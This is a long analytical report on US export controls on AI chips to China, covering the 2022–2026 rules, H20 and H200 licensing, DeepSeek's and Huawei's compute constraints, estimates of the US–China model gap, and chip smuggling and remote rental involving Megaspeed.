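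The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. The bureau had seen credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. Businesses had complained that the 2022 rule took effect too quickly. The bureau replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

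### Memory, machines and country quotas

Until December 2024, a Chinese chip designer could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea and mount it beside a processor made in China. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) made HBM a controlled product, on the grounds that advanced AI models need its capacity and speed. The new control did not cover memory already mounted in a finished chip, so China continued to receive HBM inside H20 chips.

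The same rule restricted more chipmaking machines. The bureau had found that Chinese manufacturers were still buying machines made outside the United States with American technology, or with components that depended on it. It now claimed authority over many foreign machines bound for the Chinese factories that worried it most, if the machines contained even one chip made with an American tool. It told exporters to presume that any chip had been made with one. The rule largely exempted countries with their own export controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands. The bureau acknowledged that China was responding to the earlier rules by building more factories and paying domestic companies to develop chipmaking machines.

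In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to stop Chinese companies from obtaining AI chips through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries. The rule sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred from buying almost any. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, received a quota of 790 million TPP for the three years to the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each.

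Small orders did not count towards the quota, and data-centre operators that met security conditions could exceed it. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

Nvidia attacked the rule, and governments in the middle tier resented their place in it. Countries that could not be sure of getting American chips also had a reason to consider buying from Huawei. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. The bureau did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026. For the 18 months in between, exporters had to rely on the announcement, which spared them a great deal of paperwork but gave them no legal protection if officials decided to enforce the rule after all.

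### The H20 ban and its reversal

The administration also changed course on the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the chip needed a licence, although its score was below every published limit. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, officials promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales.

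This arrangement was legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control act bars the government from charging a fee for a licence. Neither company had a reason to sue over a deal that reopened its market, so no court ruled on it. The deal also raised very little money. Beijing summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, so Nvidia sold hardly any.

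### The rule of January 15, 2026

The H200 is a much more powerful chip. It has the same processor as the H100, and so the same score of 15,824, but its memory is larger and faster. Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) traces the decision to a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang.

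The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States that had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names along with the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for data centres are well above the limit. The rule gives little explanation of why a processor that the bureau treated as a military danger in 2023 was now suitable for export.

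An exporter has to meet a long list of conditions to qualify for case-by-case review, which does not guarantee a licence. To protect American customers, for example, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity that would otherwise have made equally or more advanced chips for American users. The promise about capacity is hard to check because TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips with closely related processes.

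Exports of a chip to China also cannot exceed 50% of its sales to US customers. If US customers have bought a million H200s, Nvidia can send up to 500,000 to China. The rule's introduction applies the cap to the number of chips shipped, whereas the binding text applies it to their combined TPP. The result is the same for a single model, because every unit has the same TPP. US sales count from the chip's launch until the date of the application, so the cap never falls, but it hardly rises once US customers switch to newer chips.

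Other conditions concern the Chinese buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describe the physical security at the buyer's site, and give the bureau a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The buyer must screen its customers so that no barred organisation can use the chips over a network. A buyer that rents out computing power needs the bureau's agreement to pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. The bureau says it will routinely check what applicants certify, but much of the information comes from the Chinese buyer, and American officials have few means of finding out who is logged in to a Chinese data centre.

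An independent laboratory must test every shipment before export, though it may test a sample from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It confirms that the chips are no faster than the application states, which prevents a company from exporting a better chip under an old name, but it cannot determine what the buyer will do with the chips.

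The tests must take place in the United States, and the relaxed policy covers only exports from there. The imaginary Californian company shipping directly from Taiwan to Shanghai would therefore face a presumption of denial even if its chip were an H200. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) gives a financial reason for the detour: the government collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form, though the chips are imported only to be exported again.

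### What China bought

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible.

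By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Officials told companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese processors for running models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips for each company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place for those chips, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* pointed out that it lacks the electricity to run them.

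Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. It then stopped shipping them, gave no reason and left them out of its forecast, AsiaOne reported. Nvidia has not published how many chips it sold. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the total would be 80,000 to 96,000. The tariff would have been about $600 million if customs valued the chips at their sale price, and less if it used a lower value.

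This estimate is consistent with the report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. It is hard to reconcile with another figure from the same sources. Two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At the same prices, those chips would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, several times what Nvidia reported. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

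Chinese companies wanted more chips than they got. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card had a total processing performance (TPP) of only 1,600, the lowest at which the 2023 limits on data-centre chips apply, 3 million of them would have the raw processing power of about 300,000 H200s. Such cards have slower memory and slower links than H200s, so they are much less useful for training a large model, but they may be good enough for running smaller ones. No rule limits their number.

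### Whether to sell

Huang is the best-known advocate of selling chips to China. He stepped down as chief executive in November 2026 but was back in the post by December 3, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. In April he had said that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

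Nvidia earns money from each sale to China and can spend some of it on designing better chips. But the revenue is additional only if Nvidia has spare production capacity. If American customers would have bought the same chips, or newer ones from the same production lines, Nvidia would have earned the money anyway, and it could not honestly certify what the January rule requires.

There is a strategic case for selling chips to China, separate from Nvidia's profits. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to keep them addicted to American technology. Engineers who have written years of code for Nvidia's software find it hard to switch to another company's chips. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, added that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market, along with the revenue and experience to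 compete abroad.

Opponents reply that chips are what China lacks most, as Anthropic's "2028" paper argues. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting profits by putting national security at risk, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). An H200 is about as fast as the chip in the earlier example of a training run, so 100,000 of them, the most Washington reportedly licensed for each buyer, could finish that run in about five weeks. With the 10,000 that several companies received, it would take almost a year.

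The military argument is harder to assess. The bureau's 2023 and 2024 rules describe how AI could speed up military planning and how Beijing tries to turn civilian technology to military use. Jeffrey Ding's finding that China lags behind the United States in turning civilian technology to military use counts against the second concern. But an army does not need many chips to run a model that a civilian company has already trained, and a licence condition against military use does little to prevent this once the company has published the model's weights.

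Much of the disagreement is about whether an H200 sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or is used alongside it. If Huawei can meet demand, an American sale takes a customer from it and adds little to China's compute. If Huawei is already selling every chip it can make, each H200 adds its full capacity to China's total. The threefold rise in server prices suggests a shortage. Beijing's import limits caused part of that rise, but prices would have risen less if Huawei had been able to fill the gap. Most H200s therefore probably add to China's compute for now.

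The case for selling could be stronger over several years, because Huawei would lose customers and have less money to develop its next chips. But Beijing can prevent that loss, and its instructions to companies seem designed to do so. It lets in some American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserves much of the work of running models for domestic suppliers. Under that policy Huawei keeps its customers, and China depends on Nvidia only until Huawei builds a chip good enough for training.

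## What the chip rules have done to Chinese AI, seen through DeepSeek and Huawei

Nobody can directly measure the effect of the chip rules, because nobody can observe the AI that China would have built without them. The years before the rules offer little basis for comparison. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rule, so Chinese companies have developed almost all their large language models under export controls.

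China's past purchases give a rough idea of the compute it has lost. In December 2025 Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, put China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls at 20–25%. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and wants to keep the controls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 will have the computing power of 23 million H100s. If China bought a fifth of that, it would get the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about five times what Epoch expects from Huawei. A fifth may be too high, because American companies now compete for every chip Nvidia can make, and Beijing was subsidising Chinese chips well before 2022. But even a tenth would be more than twice Huawei's expected output.

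It is harder to say how much better those chips would have made Chinese models. DeepSeek is the usual example of how far a company can get without them.

### DeepSeek's chips and its training bill

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models of the time on many tests. The company reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips, and had used 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

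The number of hours is believable. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight and token, this takes

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The main training run took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, so each chip performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about a third of an H800's top speed on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast.

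DeepSeek said the $5.6 million excluded its earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning. It later put the cost of that training at $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours, which excludes the cost of training V3. Investors took the two models as a sign that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

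DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, American chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023, so the model is weak evidence that China can do without American chips. It is stronger evidence of how the 2022 rule affected Chinese engineers. To cope with the H800's slow links, they set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips. This was clever, but it left 15% fewer units for calculation.

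DeepSeek itself has described chips as its main problem. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that the company had never lacked money and that the obstacle was the embargo on advanced chips. According to McGuire, DeepSeek was still calling compute its biggest constraint in December 2025. Companies often blame shortages for their shortcomings, but DeepSeek's complaint also contradicts Chinese officials and state media, who tend to call the controls futile.

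DeepSeek has tried to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend chips. Running a model on them is easier than training one, because a company can divide its users' requests among many small groups of chips. Training requires thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can stop the work. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

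V4 Pro followed in April 2026. In June, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported a claim from the Shenzhen government that a Huawei-led team had refined a DeepSeek model of that size on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Such refinement, called post-training, usually takes much less compute than the original training; for R1 it took about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3 had. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training as a whole.

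By December 2026 DeepSeek was running its newest model, V4.1 Flash, on Huawei's Ascend 950 for a substantial share of its customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from two hours of operation. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens, for most of which the system reused stored results from earlier work. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each user received about 138 tokens a second. These speeds are high, but the figures do not show how many chips DeepSeek needed to reach them, which matters more when chips are scarce.

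DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Until now it has used Ascend mainly to run models, which implies that Nvidia chips did most of the training for V4 and V4.1.

### How many months behind

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested V4 Pro in April on nine sets of tasks, ranging from hacking puzzles to contest mathematics. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

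p = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts them on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. It should solve 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

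CAISI converted the gap in scores into months by fitting one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones. The Chinese line was about eight months behind. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. Most of the disagreement over this comparison is about which tests to use. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, because both models solved nearly every problem. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can hardly tune a model to a private test, or train it on the questions by accident, as they can with public tests.

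CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the export controls and would like them to look effective. In its favour, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly. However, outsiders cannot check PortBench.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the newer Chinese model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had ranked GLM-5.2 between two much more recent Anthropic models.

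Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In a second comparison, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so their lag was probably below its long-run average early in 2026. The gap between open-weight and closed models was eight points on the index, which Epoch AI likens to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took about eight months to make that improvement, so points do not convert neatly into months.

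The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people who agree on models' scores can still calculate different lags. Suppose the best American model scores 148 in October, its successor scores 153 the following January, and a Chinese model scores 150 that July. The Chinese model's lag is nine months if measured from the October model, which it has beaten, and six months if measured from the January model, which it has not yet matched. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a lag of just under eight months. This ambiguity is one reason to prefer trend lines, which also depend less on who happened to release a model last.

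Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cited a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index and described the two countries as near parity. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. These small gaps can coexist with a lag of many months, because they measure differences in test scores, and most of the easier test questions no longer separate the models.

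Estimates based on many tests mostly put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. They cover only released models, so they miss any that companies in either country have kept private. The gap may now be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be as long as nine months, and named export controls among the causes.

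### Huawei's factories and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei has depended heavily on foreign parts. Engineers who took apart the 910C, its best chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made almost three million processor dies (single pieces of silicon) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch, Huawei got some of them through an intermediary called Sophgo.

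Huawei now has to rely more on SMIC, whose yield (the share of dies that work) is a closely guarded number. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of close to 40% for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20% a year earlier. Large dies are the hardest to make because each has more room for a defect. If defects fall at random on the silicon, then

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*),

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch imagines that 70% of Huawei's phone processors work, at 137 square millimetres each. With the same density of defects, only 18% of the 910C's dies would work, at about 665 square millimetres, but 35% would at 400.

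The new Ascend 950 uses dies of about 400 square millimetres. If the formula holds, the smaller dies give Huawei roughly twice as much working silicon from each wafer, though each chip is weaker. McGuire noticed that the 950 would be slower than the 910C and took this as a sign that SMIC was struggling. Epoch gives much the same explanation, that Huawei chose smaller dies to improve its yield.

SMIC's capacity is growing. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. It no longer expected that capacity to limit Ascend production. Huawei is also building its own factories.

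High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the American ban of December 2024 took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026, and China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM. The table shows Epoch's estimate of what Huawei will make in 2026 and where the memory comes from.

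| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. Still, only about one chip in six would contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's 950PR chip has slower memory, so the company aims it at processing the question, which involves more calculation and less data fetching than writing the reply.

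Huawei's memory shortage should ease. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. By then, the speed of each chip will be a greater obstacle than memory. Huawei's Ascend 950 processes eight-bit numbers about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Huawei cannot easily catch up on speed without better chipmaking machines. SMIC uses older lithography machines and exposes the same layer several times to print finer patterns, which is slow and costly. It still fits only half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch does not expect such machines to make a difference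 before 2030.

Huawei has two ways around this. It links up to 8,192 chips into one system, compared with Nvidia's 72, although data moves more slowly across such a large network. It also plans to stack two layers of circuits, first in phones and from 2030 in Ascend chips. American controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers. However, Nvidia should be stacking denser circuits by 2028.

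### Where the 4% comes from

Anthropic's "2028" paper puts Huawei's compute output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both figures come from McGuire's article. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company would make by their total processing performance, and calculated two cases for Huawei.

The 4% and 2% figures come from McGuire's high case, which he considered very aggressive. It assumes Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case, with half as many chips, Huawei's share is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. Anthropic chose the figures more generous to Huawei without mentioning that they were an upper estimate.

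Epoch's later calculation gives almost the same result for 2026 with different inputs. It expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei, each on average as powerful as 0.59 H100s, and 5.9 million from Nvidia, each as powerful as 3.9:

(1.5 × 0.59) ÷ (5.9 × 3.9) ≈ 0.04.

Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would stay at around 1% until 2028.

This percentage compares the two companies' production in one year, so it doesn't measure China's total compute relative to America's. It leaves out chips already in use, other Chinese designers such as Cambricon, and the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. Nvidia also sells worldwide, including to China. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, a much smaller ratio than the 25 to one between the two companies' output.

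Imports explain part of the difference. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, about what an H100 uses with its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million chips, with more total compute than Huawei will make in 2026.

### Shortage and self-reliance

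Supporters of the controls think that limiting China's compute holds it back. If so, we would expect Chinese developers to complain of a shortage, buy American chips when they can, and fall further behind as models need more compute. They have complained, and in 2026 they paid three times the earlier price for H200 servers. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge" and did not expect imports to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

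But Chinese models had not clearly fallen further behind by the summer of 2026, when CAISI's two tests showed lags close to the average since 2023. Supporters such as Anthropic attribute this to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. If the new American rules close those routes, the lag should grow, and Ahmed's nine-month figure could be an early sign of that.

Critics think the controls push China towards efficiency and self-reliance. On that view, Chinese companies should get more out of each chip, Huawei should gain customers, and Chinese chips should eventually rival American ones. DeepSeek's work on V3 and the price of V4 Pro both fit the first of these expectations. CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests than the American model closest to it in ability, though the difference ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Huawei has also gained customers.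 Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

Chinese chips are still far behind American ones. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as fast as Huawei's, and Epoch expects the difference to reach 17.5 times in 2027. Beijing's plans for a domestic chip industry are older than the controls, as Anthropic points out, but Chinese companies had little reason to help carry them out while they could buy Nvidia's best chips. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes a future in which customers have grown used to local suppliers and developers depend on Chinese software. Every company that runs a large model on Ascend finds faults that Huawei can fix. DeepSeek has now published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash, so others can start from its solutions.

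The self-reliance argument seems to me much stronger against the limits on chip sales than against the limits on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). When Washington stops Nvidia from selling chips in China, Huawei gains customers, but it has fewer chips to sell them if it can't buy HBM. The limits on machines and memory also create business for Chinese suppliers such as CXMT, but they need years to build the factories.

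The shortage may limit how widely China uses AI more than it limits the quality of its best models. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care less about building artificial general intelligence than about putting AI into factories, hospitals and public services. A model eight months old may be good enough for that, but the country needs a great many chips to run it. McGuire found that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and attributed the gap mainly to China's lack of chips.

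DeepSeek's V5 should show whether Huawei's chips can train a leading model from scratch. DeepSeek reportedly aims to train it on Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). A training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 Ascend 950DTs about five weeks at 40% of their top speed, which may be optimistic given Huawei's software. Epoch expects Huawei to make only a little over three times that many 950DTs in 2026, so even if the training succeeds, DeepSeek will be competing for those chips with other Chinese companies that want them.

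## Chips smuggled and rented abroad, from Megaspeed to the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies can get around US export controls on American chips by buying chips that a middleman has smuggled through a third country, which is illegal, or by renting chips in a foreign data centre, which was generally legal until November 2026. Supporters of the controls blame both practices for keeping Chinese models from falling further behind.

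Smuggling is easier because Nvidia seldom deals with the company that will use its chips. Computer makers such as Super Micro and Gigabyte build the chips into servers, which often pass through several distributors on the way to a data centre. Until November 2026 a dealer in Malaysia could usually receive a server full of H100s without a licence, because the 2023 rule covered Vietnam and Saudi Arabia but not Malaysia. American export law still applies to the chips abroad, so the dealer would break it by sending the server on to Shanghai, but by then the American seller would no longer know where the server was.

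A developer in Hangzhou can rent chips in Johor, the Malaysian state beside Singapore, without moving any hardware. It sends its code and data over the internet and downloads the trained model's weights. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network falls outside the export rules, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally train a model on rented chips even if the export rules barred anyone from shipping those chips to it.

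### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud-computing company and an Nvidia customer. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted some of its chips to China. Both companies deny wrongdoing. There were no reports of charges against either by November 11, according to *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026).

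Press reports about Megaspeed describe both renting and smuggling. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Under the 2009 opinion, that arrangement alone probably broke no export rule. The criminal investigation depends on whether chips physically went to China.

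That investigation has been slow. The Department of Justice (2026) says the Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over, and Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request. Washington had put Megaspeed on the Entity List by November 24, 2026, about 17 months after the inspection and after the case had become a public scandal. It also listed six other companies, including Megaspeed's Malaysian and Indonesian subsidiaries.

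The scandal also led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign on November 12, and he was out of the job for 11 days. He left after reports of an undisclosed relationship between him and Alice Huang, which raised the question of whether Nvidia had treated her company too leniently. US officials allege that she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Beijing calls the allegation baseless, and Jensen Huang says he does not believe it. Nvidia's board reinstated him under pressure from President Trump while AI shares were falling, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Trump's investment accounts hold millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, though the White House says outside institutions manage them independently.

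On December 3 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) points out that he had long denied this. He said Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed when it refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes.

The Straits Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips, while NPR reported that he learned of the government's investigation in 2024. Both accounts could be true, since he could have known of the investigation without believing the suspicion behind it. But if NPR is right, he knew of the investigation for at least five months before Nvidia cut Megaspeed off.

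The timing matters because, under export law, a seller "knows" that a buyer will divert goods if it is aware of a high probability of this, and a court can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. Huang says Nvidia complied with the law, did not sell restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, and cannot control what happens further down the supply chain. On November 30, Nvidia said it would hire a chief compliance officer and require overseas buyers to use software that tracks where its chips are.

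Senators also want to know what the government did, and their committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. House Democrats have asked him whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. In its statement, the Justice Department did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of anything.

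### How many chips

SemiAnalysis estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, or roughly a million chips. It reaches this figure by comparing the number of chips that leave the factories with the much smaller number that data centres outside China report having. The firm sells much of the underlying data to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check the total.

In trade statistics, China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Nanos and colleagues explain that most countries' figures disagree to some extent and that this gap is partly innocent. Taiwan records where a shipment goes, whereas China records where the goods were made. If a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and later to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The customs category also includes ordinary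 servers, which anyone may sell to China. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the indirect trade. If Taiwan ships very little directly, even a modest indirect trade will produce a large ratio.

The prices are better evidence. Servers that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, although cheaper ordinary servers pulled that average down. Only servers full of AI chips cost so much. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in the public statistics for 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be

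$11 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 = 220,000 chips,

which would draw about 0.3 gigawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. Licensed H200s could account for a little of this, but they had to leave from the United States, so they are an unlikely explanation for servers coming from Malaysia. Four fifths of the 1.5 gigawatts must have arrived in earlier years or by other routes. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source is re-export from the United States itself.

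An earlier independent estimate is lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. At that rate, smuggling a million chips would take about seven years, so SemiAnalysis's total can be right only if smuggling has grown a great deal since 2024. The public evidence supports a figure in the hundreds of thousands better than it supports a million. Even 500,000 H100s would have more than half the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's whole output in 2026.

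Reporters have traced far fewer chips to particular buildings. The New York Times found nearly 400 servers at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui with ties to Alice Huang and her family, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). The companies had pledged the servers as collateral for loans and listed their serial numbers in filings with China's central bank. The reporters looked up the numbers on Super Micro's and Gigabyte's websites. Most of the servers contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwell chips, which Washington does not license for China. At eight chips each, 400 servers would hold 3,200 chips.

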